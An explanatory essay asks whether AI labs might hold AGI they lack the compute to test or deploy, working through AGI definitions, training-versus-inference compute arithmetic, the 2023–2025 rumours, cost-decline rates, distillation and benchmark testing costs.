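# Whether AI labs already hold AGI that they lack the compute to test or deploy

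## What the claim says and what would have to be true

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches skilled humans across most intellectual work. According to METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, several companies have said they intend to build one. These companies train their models in private, and months can pass between when a model first works and when the public can use it. Since at least 2023, some outsiders have suspected that one of these companies, usually OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, already has AGI. A more specific version of this suspicion is that the company has kept quiet because it lacks the compute, meaning the processing capacity of specialised chips, to test the system or offer it to anyone.

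### Training, inference and tokens

A developer uses compute first to train a model and then to run it. Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a large body of text piece by piece. It continues with refinement such as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards successful attempts. Running the finished model to produce output is called inference. Models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and each token written requires another pass through the model.

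The training bill stops when training stops, while the inference bill grows with use. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in August 2025 that most of what the company was building out was for inference, and that without the cost of training it would be "a very profitable company", a remark that Willison (2025) recorded. The compute that inference takes is roughly a product:

compute for inference = compute per token × tokens per task × number of tasks

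A larger model usually needs more compute per token. A model that reasons at length before answering writes more tokens per task, and a popular model receives more tasks. So a model may be easy to run for one researcher but impossible to offer to a hundred million customers.

### Four conditions

Anyone who says that a lab holds AGI it lacks the compute to test or deploy is asserting four things at once:

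1. The system exists. A developer has trained it, as opposed to having a plan for it.
2. It reaches the bar for AGI under some definition.
3. Nobody has tested it properly, or the public cannot use it.
4. The reason is a shortage of compute, and not safety, unfinished work or commercial choice.

Each part of the claim can be true while the others are false. For example, it is not unusual for a lab to have a finished model that customers cannot use. OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it was testing o3, its next reasoning model, as Nolan reported in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations* (2025). Developers test models before selling them, which can explain the delay without AGI or a chip shortage.

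AGI also does not have to be secret. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may look back on the model as the arrival of AGI. OpenAI also limited access to some of the model's abilities for a reason other than a shortage of chips. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, it restricted the most dangerous hacking abilities to a small group of vetted users.

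A lab can be short of compute without having a secret system, because a popular product alone can require more chips than the lab has. TMTPost's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI*, a Chinese article from September 2026, reported that Sachin Katti, who is responsible for OpenAI's compute, said the company was still short and should perhaps have bought more.

If nobody has tested the system properly, then nobody, including its developer, has good grounds for saying that it is AGI. It might still be AGI, but the developer would not be hiding anything it knew. The version of the claim in which a lab *knows* it has AGI requires the lab to have already done a good deal of testing, and to have had the compute for it.

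Compute and commercial choice are also hard to separate. In a discussion in the AI newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, one participant argued that with more GPUs, the chips on which most models run, OpenAI would have released its stronger models by then. The other replied that more chips would only change which model was held back. A company ten times richer would release GPT-5 but keep GPT-6 private, because its ambitions would always exceed its inference budget. This reply has some merit, since a lab almost never lacks the chips to run a model at all, but prefers to use them for something else. It is fair to say that compute was the reason for withholding a model if the same company would release it given many more chips but the same safety rules, unfinished work and business plan.

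The claim needs all four conditions, so its probability is the chance that the system exists, times the chance that it reaches the bar if it exists, and so on down the list. This means the claim can be unlikely even if each condition seems likely. To illustrate with made-up numbers, someone who is certain that unreleased models exist and gives each of the other three conditions a 60 per cent chance, given the ones before it, would give the whole claim about 22 per cent.

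### Three bars for AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition sets no condition on release or running cost, so on a plain reading an unreleased model could qualify.

Researchers at Google DeepMind wanted something finer. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, set out a ladder for systems that handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including the learning of new skills:

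- Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than every human

The percentiles compare the system only with people who have the skill in question, and a system earns a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues regard Competent as the best match for many older definitions of AGI. They put the chatbots of 2023 at Emerging and wrote that no public system had reached Competent, which leaves open whether an unreleased one had. Their fourth principle, "Focus on Potential, not Deployment", requires a developer only to demonstrate that a system can do the tasks, not to release it. They criticise OpenAI's definition because it relies on economic value, which a system can't produce until it is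 in use, and legal or social obstacles could keep a capable system from producing any.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, uses a much more demanding definition. It defines AGI as a "commercially available" system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. Its inference may cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and 2050 as the median year if they do. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, gave 2047 as the median year.

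Suppose a lab has tested a model and kept it to itself. The model does most cognitive tasks as well as the median skilled professional, and it costs ten times that professional's wage to run. Morris and colleagues would call it Competent AGI. It probably doesn't meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, because the charter requires outperforming humans and the model only matches the median professional. Morris and colleagues place the charter's threshold nearer to Exceptional. The model fails the survey's definition on skill, cost and availability.

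If the lab improves the model to the 99th percentile at the same cost, the model could meet the charter's definition but not the survey's. Greater ability would not help it meet the survey's definition, because nobody can buy the model and it is still twice as expensive as that definition allows. Under the survey's definition, "AGI that the lab cannot afford to deploy" is a contradiction in terms. The forecasts of 2050 and 2047 are therefore poor evidence against a hidden system, because the panel was forecasting a product on the market. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, also includes cost in its definition, which requires that AI can automate most purely cognitive labour at better quality, speed and cost than humans.

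At the other end of the scale, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading chatbots were already AGI because they could attempt such a wide range of tasks. By that standard, the labs do have AGI, and anyone with a subscription can use it. Morris and colleagues object that breadth is not enough if the answers are unreliable.

OpenAI has used more than one standard for AGI. At the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, Altman said AGI would come when AI systems could learn continuously. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, published by Second Thoughts, describes this as a gap its writer had never heard him name before. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft reportedly contained a financial test, under which AGI had to produce returns of around $100 billion for early investors, according to The Decoder, citing The Information. A model that OpenAI could not afford to serve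 would be unlikely to earn that much. The AGI label also had financial consequences until April 2026, when the two companies rewrote their deal so that OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments no longer depended on its technical progress, according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026).

The most recent figures from OpenAI's leaders have the same weakness. In an interview with TIME in August 2026, Altman said that OpenAI would have a system he considered AGI before the end of the year, and Mark Chen, its head of research, said it was about 80 per cent of the way there. Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026) points out that the percentage is an internal estimate and that no universal scale exists for measuring it. According to TMTPost, Altman also said that OpenAI was "not quite" at AGI yet and that the year-end system would be internal,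 so customers, regulators and rivals could not check it. Taken at face value, his remarks mean that OpenAI did not have AGI in August 2026, by a standard only he could apply.

Some researchers would drop the term "AGI". *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that abilities arrive unevenly, with no clear point at which AI becomes AGI, and that policy should follow specific abilities: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert virology and fully autonomous AI research. That is sensible policy advice, and it helps here too, because two honest people could agree on whether a lab has a model that can do a month of research alone.

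### Four things a shortage could block

"Lacks the compute to test or deploy" runs together activities that need very different amounts.

To run one copy, the developer loads the model onto enough chips to hold it and processes one request at a time. The developer has to do this during training anyway, to see whether the model is improving.

Testing a model properly requires many tasks, several attempts at each, and different prompts and tools, since a poor set-up can hide what the model can do. It also requires checking for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. The tester decides the number of tasks in advance, so the work is large but finite.

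When a lab deploys the model across the company, hundreds or thousands of staff use it for code, experiments and analysis. This demand has no natural limit, because staff who find the model useful will use it more. Their use also takes up chips that researchers want for training the next model.

Serving millions of people multiplies the computing load again. Customers decide when to use the system, so the company needs spare capacity for the busiest times, and it has to provide the service at a price people will pay.

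A shortage that rules out serving millions of users may not affect the other three, depending partly on how a company divides its chips. Lennart Heim, a compute researcher, told ChinaTalk, a technology policy newsletter, that leading companies have a continuing internal contest over compute, in which more for research leaves less for deployment. A reader objected that research teams receive budgets in advance and queue enough experiments to use them fully. If the reader is right, a rush of customers does not take chips away from the people testing a new model, and a company's inability to serve a model is not evidence that it cannot test it.

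### The rumours of 2023 to January 2025

The phrase "AGI has been achieved internally" spread from a post of 18 September 2023 by an account called Jimmy Apples. The Independent's *ChatGPT boss says he’s created human-level AI, then says he’s ‘just memeing’* reported that Altman wrote the same words on the Reddit forum r/singularity about a week later, hours after a major ChatGPT update. He soon edited the comment to say that he was joking and that "when agi is achieved it will not be announced with a reddit comment", as quoted by DailyAI. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AGI Has Been Achieved Internally* called the sentence untrue but conceded that outsiders could not really know, because the term is vague and the company is secretive. An anonymous post and a joke are very weak evidence for a hidden system.

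The second wave, in January 2025, had more evidence behind it. OpenAI had just shown large gains with its reasoning models, and its employees were posting teasers. Fortune (2025) quoted a news report in which unnamed sources described several OpenAI staff as "both jazzed and spooked" by recent progress. The writer Gwern Branwen then suggested that these models could produce the data for training better ones, and that OpenAI might have crossed the threshold to AI that improves itself. His theory does not depend on a chip shortage, because if a model is most valuable for training its successor, a lab has a reason to reserve it for internal use however many chips it owns.

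Altman answered in a post on 20 January 2025 that "we are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it" (Windows Central, 2025). He asked his followers to cut their expectations a hundredfold. Three days earlier, Noam Brown, a leading OpenAI researcher, had written that plenty of research problems remained unsolved.

Altman had an interest in the matter, gave no definition of AGI, and had claimed earlier that month that OpenAI knew how to build it. Still, the second half of his sentence is some evidence that OpenAI had no AGI. If it had one it couldn't deploy, he could have stopped at "not gonna deploy" without lying, but he added "nor have we built it", which denies that the system exists. Later events fit the denial. When GPT-5 came out that August, Second Thoughts found the release uneventful and judged that current systems were still not AGI. This evidence doesn't cover what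 labs have trained since, and Altman himself reopened the question that same August by saying that OpenAI had better models it lacked the capacity to offer.

### What outsiders should see

Outsiders cannot inspect the labs' servers, but different reasons for holding a model back should leave different evidence. The evidence overlaps, because a company can be short of chips and worried about safety at the same time. Commercial reasons are the hardest to identify, since they can look like a compute shortage from outside. As the standard for AGI, TMTPost reasonably proposes requiring a clear advantage over humans on a broad, independently sampled set of economically valuable tasks, rather than selected demonstrations.

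| What to look at | If compute is the reason | If safety is the reason | If the system is unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| First users | Those who pay most, under tight usage limits | Vetted users, whatever others would pay | Nobody, or testers who report faults |
| What ends the wait | New data centres, better chips, or a smaller model that learns from the large one | New safeguards or an outside evaluation | Further training, perhaps under a new version name |
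| Use inside the company | Steady use on the most valuable work | Limits on staff too, sometimes a pause | Experiments and little daily work |
| Test results | High scores in many fields, perhaps from few runs | High scores in dangerous fields, or reports of bad behaviour | Uneven scores, with failures on long tasks |
| Rivals with more chips | They release a comparable system | They meet the same worry and may hold back too | They have nothing comparable to sell |

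## Whether a lab can train a model it cannot afford to run

Training a large model takes tens of thousands of chips for months. When training ends, the developer can use the same chips to run the model. A lab with a finished AGI would therefore already have the hardware to run it, and probably many copies at once. Some writers call this a compute overhang. The online essay *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* uses the term for a world in which the hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists before the software does. It argues that training a language model takes several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more compute than running a single copy.

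### From a training run to running copies

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. To process one token, the chips do about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each active parameter. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and the active parameters are the ones in use. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, because the chips must also work out how every parameter should change. If N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text, then:

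training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

compute to generate one token ≈ 2 × N

Dividing training compute by the compute needed to generate one token gives 3 × D, where D is the number of tokens processed in training. So in the time that training took, the same chips could in principle generate three times as many tokens as the model was trained on.

Suppose a lab trains a model with 1 trillion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens. Training takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ per second for 100 days. Generating one token takes 2 trillion operations, so at the same rate the cluster could generate about 17 million tokens per second. That is enough to run about 350,000 parallel copies, or streams, at 50 tokens per second each, which is faster than people read.

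100 days is a realistic length for the training run. *Counting AGIs* (Stewart Hunter and Taylor, 2024) uses the same length for all its estimates and cites data showing that no leading model had trained for more than 180 days. A smaller cluster could do the same training in 180 days and would run about 190,000 streams.

The number of parameters does not affect this result. A model ten times larger needs ten times the compute for each token it writes, but it also needs ten times the compute to train on the same text. A lab that trained it in 100 days would have a cluster ten times larger, which could run the same 350,000 streams.

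This weakens a worry raised in *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022), that models with 10 to 100 trillion parameters might come close to AGI but could be too expensive to train, and perhaps to run. Training a 100-trillion-parameter model on 50 trillion tokens would take 3 × 10²⁸ operations if all its parameters were active. A lab without the chips to run many copies of such a model would also have lacked the chips to train it in any reasonable time.

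A lab could get round this by training a very large model on very little text. Training a model with 10 trillion parameters on 5 trillion tokens would still take 3 × 10²⁶ operations, but the cluster could run only about 35,000 streams. A lab would have little reason to do this. The model would get half a token per parameter, whereas the usual rule for making the best use of training compute, which Stewart Hunter and Taylor also cite, is about 20.

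Reinforcement learning strengthens the case that a lab can run what it trains. The model often makes many attempts at each task, which means much of the work is inference. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the cost of reinforcement learning has been growing towards that of pretraining. A lab that does a lot of it will have run its model on a large scale for weeks before training ends.

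A lab also owns more chips than those in its training cluster. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's growth, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. He estimated that a training run of 10²⁷ operations would need at least 200,000 of them. Using about half of the company's chips for three months would have been "pretty irresponsible", he said, because OpenAI also needed chips for customers and experiments. By the same ratio, the example run would need at least 60,000 chips. A lab the size of OpenAI at that time would own up to eight times as many, though most would be in use for other work.

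### Why generating text is less efficient than training

The figure of 350,000 streams does not account for chips working less efficiently when a model writes than when it trains. During training, the text already exists, so the chips can process thousands of tokens at once. When the model writes, it has to produce tokens one at a time because each depends on those before it, and the chips must fetch the active parameters from memory again for every new token.

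Fetching is slow compared with arithmetic. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do roughly 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. If each parameter takes up two bytes, a single request does only two operations with each parameter fetched, which leaves the arithmetic units waiting for more data. Operators therefore process many requests together, so that the chips fetch each parameter once and use it for the whole batch. A batch of about 300 requests keeps the arithmetic units busy, while a batch of 30 leaves them idle nine-tenths of the time.

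The size of the batch depends on memory. The example model's parameters take up 2,000 gigabytes, the memory of 25 H100s. Parameters that are inactive for a given token also take up memory, so a model with the same number of active parameters but five times as many in total would need 125 H100s, still a tiny part of the cluster.

Long contexts make the problem worse. The context is all the text a model is working from, including what it has written so far. The chips keep a record of each token in it so that they don't have to process the whole text again at every step. If that record takes 100 kilobytes per token, a request with a context of 100,000 tokens needs 10 gigabytes, and 300 such requests need 3,000 gigabytes, which is more than the active parameters need. The chips must also read through the record for each new token. The work expected of AGI, such as a week of programming or a research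 project, tends to involve contexts of this length. Memory now makes up nearly two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips, according to a May 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

If all this cuts the chips' efficiency to a tenth of what it is in training, they can still run about 35,000 streams. The tenth is a rough allowance, and very long contexts could push the real figure lower. But it already amounts to almost two chips per stream, by You's ratio, and operators who can fill their batches should do better.

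A leading lab already runs AI for its own work on about this scale. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to Soni's September Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor. The number comes from Anthropic and covers only what Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* calls the company's "most-used internal platform".

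An agent doesn't use a stream full-time, because it spends part of its time waiting for programs to finish. Mint also reported that Anthropic's monitoring system analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. If they all came from those 30,000 agents, each agent made a decision about every 80 seconds. The agents may therefore have needed fewer than 30,000 full-time streams, and smaller models would have reduced the number of chips further. Even so, Anthropic was running tens of thousands of agents for its own staff while also selling Claude to customers. A company in that position seems unlikely to lack the compute to try out a new model internally, unless the new model needs vastly more compute for each task.

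### Estimates of how many AGIs could run

Several people have used this kind of calculation to estimate how many AGIs the world would have soon after the first one. Stewart Hunter and Taylor give the general form, which divides the available compute by the compute one AGI needs. They write that if the number is small, the world just after AGI would look almost the same as before. A hundred million AGIs, each as productive as a typical American worker, would be like doubling the American workforce.

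Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made one such estimate for GPT-4. According to *Counting AGIs*, he assumed that training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations over 115 days, or 3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. He estimated that the model had about 500 billion parameters and so needed about 1 trillion operations per token. The same computing power could therefore generate 3 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each, or 60,000 at the 50 tokens a second used above. The example cluster can run almost six times as many copies, mainly because its model trained on five times as much text.

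Davidson then assumed that GPT-5 would have ten times the parameters and ten times the training text, and that GPT-6 would repeat the jump, which gave 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6. But according to Transformer, citing Epoch AI, OpenAI used less pretraining compute for the actual GPT-5 than for the model before it. The method still works, but the larger numbers relied on forecast training runs that didn't happen on schedule.

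Other estimates are higher. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, assumed in 2024 that better algorithms would keep the cost of running each new model flat, and suggested a figure of perhaps 100 million human-equivalents. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected the clusters of around 2027 to run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. At Davidson's slower rate of 10 tokens a second, the example cluster would run 1.7 million streams before any loss of efficiency, so Amodei's "millions" does not require unusual assumptions about hardware.

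Another method starts from the human brain. One reader commenting on *Counting AGIs* thought 10¹⁴ operations a second was the best guess for what a brain does, and another preferred about 10¹⁵. The example cluster could run about 350,000 brains by the lower guess and 35,000 by the higher. These figures match the two stream counts above only by coincidence, since nobody knows how many operations an artificial system needs to do what a brain does.

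All these estimates depend on how much useful work one copy does. Davidson counted every 10 tokens per second of GPT-4 output as one copy, but 300,000 such copies could not do the work of 300,000 skilled professionals. *Counting AGIs* uses five methods, one of which adjusts for how capable the system is per token. This correction could be enormous, and the strongest argument for a real shortage of compute depends on it.

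### If one worker needs a thousand streams

A developer can often get better results from the same model by using more compute on each task, which is called inference scaling. The model can reason for longer before it answers, or make many attempts and keep the best. If AGI-level work takes 1,000 streams for each task, the 35,000 streams are enough for 35 workers.

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about risks from AI, considers a lab that reaches a new level of ability by using 100 times more inference. The lab can run the new system on only 1 per cent as many tasks as if it had reached that level through pretraining. It might instead run the system on as many tasks but 100 times more slowly, which would get no more work done per day.

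Ord also offered a rule of thumb that multiplying inference by ten improves ability roughly as much as multiplying pretraining compute by five, or 0.7 of an order of magnitude. Earlier studies put the figure between half an order of magnitude and a full one. By Ord's rule, using 1,000 streams on each task would make the example model perform like one trained with about 125 times the compute, or nearly 4 × 10²⁸ operations. That is far beyond You's forecast for the largest training runs before 2027. So a lab could reach a level of ability years before it could train a model that had that ability without the extra inference. In the meantime, it could run the system for a few dozen tasks but not for the public, even though it had no trouble training the underlying model.

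The cost would be high. OpenAI's most capable public model, GPT-6 Astra, costs customers $50 per million tokens it writes, according to the company's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*. A stream that writes 50 tokens a second produces 180,000 tokens an hour, which costs $9. A thousand streams cost $9,000 an hour, not counting the text they read, or 100 times as much as a professional paid $90 an hour. The lab's own costs would be lower than its prices, but probably not 100 times lower.

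Ord noted that many methods of inference scaling reach a plateau, after which more compute adds little, though labs were pushing the plateaus back quickly. OpenAI's demonstration of its o3 model used 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model did. Extra inference helps most on tasks that take people a long time and when someone can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. AGI under most definitions has to be good at nearly everything, including work where nobody can easily tell which of a thousand attempts is the best. A lab could have a system that is superhuman at proofs when it runs 1,000 streams but still mediocre at managing a project, however many it runs.

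The same unevenness makes the shortage less severe on average, because a lab can use 1,000 streams on a hard problem and a single stream on an easy one. If 1 per cent of tasks needed 1,000 streams and the rest needed one, the average would be about 11, and the example cluster could handle around 3,200 tasks at once rather than 35.

Even 35 workers could complete about 1,000 day-long tasks in a month, which would give the lab good evidence of what the system could do, however much a large set of benchmarks would cost. Ord similarly concluded that if the first human-level systems cost more than human workers, there could be a period before they change the economy when researchers study them for safety and companies demonstrate them to world leaders. His scenario is close to the rumour, except that the lab tests its AGI and shows it to people.

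Readers discussing *Counting AGIs* disagreed about how long such a period would last. One expected the first transformative AI to need every available technique and a huge amount of inference, so that no single copy would count as transformative on its own. Another agreed that the first AGI might be absurdly inefficient, but expected it to make itself cheaper to run within hours or days. The reply was that the lab would have gained something like one Einstein, and that the field already has brilliant researchers without improving overnight. That seems right for a system that can do only a few dozen people's work. Adding thirty-five researchers to a company with thousands of staff would be unlikely to cut its costs by a factor of 100 in a week.

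### How long a shortage could last

The cost of any given level of AI ability has fallen quickly, so a compute shortage would delay a system's release only for a limited time. A system 100 times too expensive to sell would become affordable in two years if costs fell tenfold a year, or in about 14 months if they fell fiftyfold a year.

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, had typically fallen about fiftyfold a year, with wide variation between benchmarks. MIT's FutureTech research group later put the fall at five- to tenfold a year. The estimates differ partly because Epoch AI compared prices per token, while FutureTech compared the cost of running a whole benchmark. Newer models often write many more tokens per task, so the price per token can fall much faster than the cost of a task. The slower rate is the better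 guide here because a lab deciding whether it can offer AGI cares about the cost of a task.

The table shows how many months it takes to close a gap at each rate.

| How far the system is from affordable | Costs fall 5x a year | Costs fall 10x a year | Costs fall 50x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times too expensive | 17 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| 100 times too expensive | 34 months | 24 months | 14 months |
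| 1,000 times too expensive | 52 months | 36 months | 21 months |

On these figures, cost can explain why a lab is holding back a recent system, but not an old one. If OpenAI had a system that was 100 times too expensive to run when the rumours spread in September 2023, it would have become affordable by the summer of 2026 even if costs fell only fivefold a year. Anyone who still believes the 2023 rumour has to assume that the system was far more than 100 times too expensive, or that OpenAI had another reason to keep it secret.

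Prices may not fall as quickly for a first AGI as they have in the past. The price of an ability usually falls because someone builds a smaller model that has it, and nobody can be sure that a small model could do everything a first AGI does. Lower prices may not free up chips either, because customers tend to ask for more as prices fall. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them. By the time a system became cheap enough to sell, a lab might already be using its chips for existing products.

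A lab without enough compute to run its AGI might be able to rent more. A reader of *Counting AGIs* argued that a company whose AGI could replace skilled remote workers would outbid everyone else for cloud computing, since it could turn chips directly into revenue, and would keep buying until most of the world's chips were running AGI. Another reader replied that customers take time to decide what to buy and that cloud providers have contracts with other companies. Stewart Hunter and Taylor also expected long-term contracts to tie up some of the supply, and weren't sure how quickly a developer could get more.

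There is compute outside the leading labs. A May 2026 Epoch AI newsletter was headlined "Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)". Inference is also easier to move than training. Ord pointed out that it does not need one giant data centre, and according to *Counting AGIs* it can run on older chips.

But the bidding argument assumes that each AGI earns more than it costs. If an AGI costs $9,000 an hour to run and does work worth $90 an hour, the lab loses money on every chip it rents. So the lab would have the least reason to rent chips for the AGI that is hardest to serve. An AGI that cost less than a human worker would attract investors and cloud providers as soon as the lab showed it to them, so keeping it secret would make the compute shortage harder to fix.

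### Distillation and GPT-6.1 Sol

A lab with an expensive system can use it to train a cheaper one, without waiting for prices to fall. In this process, called distillation, the expensive model, which may be large or use a lot of inference, produces answers. The lab trains a smaller or faster model to give the same answers directly.

Ord explained the idea through AlphaGo Zero, the program DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go. DeepMind started with a model that estimated, from a board position, which moves were promising and who would win. Two copies then played 25,000 games against each other. Before each move, a search program ran the model thousands of times to explore possible continuations. The search produced better moves than the model could alone, but each move took far more computation. DeepMind then trained the model to predict the moves the search had selected, so that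 running it once captured some of what had previously taken thousands of runs. DeepMind repeated the cycle with the improved model.

A lab could do something similar with an AGI that needs 1,000 streams per task. If the streams are parallel attempts and the system keeps the best one, the 35 workers would produce about 15 billion tokens of finished work over 100 days. That is far less than the 50 trillion tokens of the original training text, but it might be enough for the later stages of training, when a model learns from a smaller amount of high-quality material. The lab would need to run the 1,000-stream system only to produce the training examples. Customers would then use the model trained on them, which would need less compute to run.

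A distilled model may copy its teacher well on common tasks but badly on rare or difficult ones. Go also had an advantage that most work lacks, because its rules determine who has won.

A similar level of ability can quickly become much cheaper. Within weeks of launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI says Sol nearly matches Astra at coding, computer use and professional work for a fifth of the price, at $10 rather than $50 per million output tokens. This is the result distillation aims for, whether or not OpenAI used Astra to train Sol. However, the difference in price may not reflect the difference in what the two models cost OpenAI to run.

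OpenAI's test results support the same conclusion. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra*, Sol matched Astra on a programming benchmark at about a fifth of the cost. On a test of computer use, Sol scored within 2.1 percentage points of Astra at about a seventh of the cost per task. Astra scored higher on a science benchmark, at 68.1 per cent, but OpenAI put its cost at $23.80 per task, compared with $5.47 for Sol. Astra also failed a safety stress test for computer use less often, in 2.4 per cent of cases compared with 4.3 per cent for Sol.

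On this evidence, a lab with an AGI that was five times too expensive to run could sell a slightly weaker version soon afterwards. A system that was 100 times too expensive would need almost three fivefold cost cuts, and the second and third might be harder than the first. In the meantime the lab would probably sell whatever cheaper model it had managed to train, so the public would be using a product fairly close to the one the lab was holding back.

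## What it costs to test a very capable model

Whether a lab has enough compute to test a system depends on how much each task takes. One system OpenAI demonstrated in December 2024 used a lot of compute per task.

### The o3 preview

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids changing according to an unstated rule, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported how an early version of OpenAI's o3 model scored on 100 non-public puzzles at two levels of compute.

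| | Lower compute | Higher compute |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens for all 100 puzzles | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Cost per puzzle (revised) | $26 | $4,560 |

The costs are the number of tokens used multiplied by a retail price per token, and ARC Prize has changed that price twice. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded the original cost as $6,677 for 400 public puzzles at lower compute, or about $17 each. The cost at higher compute was not disclosed. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of another OpenAI model, o1-pro, which raised the cost at lower compute to about $200 per puzzle. In December 2025 it adopted the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens, which gives the costs in the table. OpenAI's actual spending is not public.

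OpenAI's o3 is the public case that best fits the claim that labs hold AGI they lack the compute to test or deploy. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle, and o3's best score cost roughly 900 times as much per puzzle. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it confirmed that the public version was not the one ARC Prize had tested. So OpenAI had a system that was too expensive to sell at its strongest setting.

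But OpenAI had the chips to test it. At the higher setting, the model used 15.2 billion tokens on 500 puzzles, including the public ones, which would cost about $1.2 million at the revised price. The example cluster, running 35,000 streams at 50 tokens a second, would generate that many tokens in under two and a half hours. OpenAI announced the scores at a public event.

ARC Prize did not consider o3 to be AGI, because it still failed some very easy tasks. Early results suggested that it might score under 30 per cent on the next version of the benchmark, even at high compute, while a smart person would score over 95 per cent. OpenAI had also trained the model on three-quarters of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training.

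The cost soon fell. The forum post *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 75 per cent for $0.49 per puzzle, about a fiftieth of what o3 had cost for a similar score eleven months earlier. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 98 per cent in 2026 for $0.52 per puzzle, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. The o3 preview's best score was lower and cost almost 9,000 times as much per puzzle.

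### The bill for the newest model

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT, 2025) used prices from April 2024 to November 2025. It found that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year, but that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose between threefold and eighteenfold a year, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer. If each token becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as many tokens, the bill still rises tenfold.

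*Gemini Takes the Lead*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's site, lists $2,486 beside Claude Opus 4.6's score on an index of ten benchmarks, which is apparently what the run cost. As a rough projection, the same kind of test would cost about $22,000 after two years if costs rose threefold a year, and about $800,000 if they rose eighteenfold a year.

A company that trains leading models could afford even $800,000, but most universities could not. Gundlach and colleagues warn that costs already strain small academic groups. On its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, ARC Prize shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, a limit that would have excluded the o3 preview at its higher setting. If a shortage of compute keeps anyone from testing a model properly, it will affect outside testers long before it affects the lab.

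### Sixty-eight open problems

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test closer to what people expect of AGI. It consists of 68 unsolved conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose ones whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets software check a proof. It gets one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours.

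Epoch AI ran five models. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, one for $218 in 15 hours and the other for $247 in 16 hours. The other four models solved none.

OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the test software counted Astra's spending at about half the real rate, accidentally giving it nearly double the intended budget. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the attempts that reached the limit actually cost $545 to $572. The extra budget produced one more solution, at a cost of $405, which they left out of the official score.

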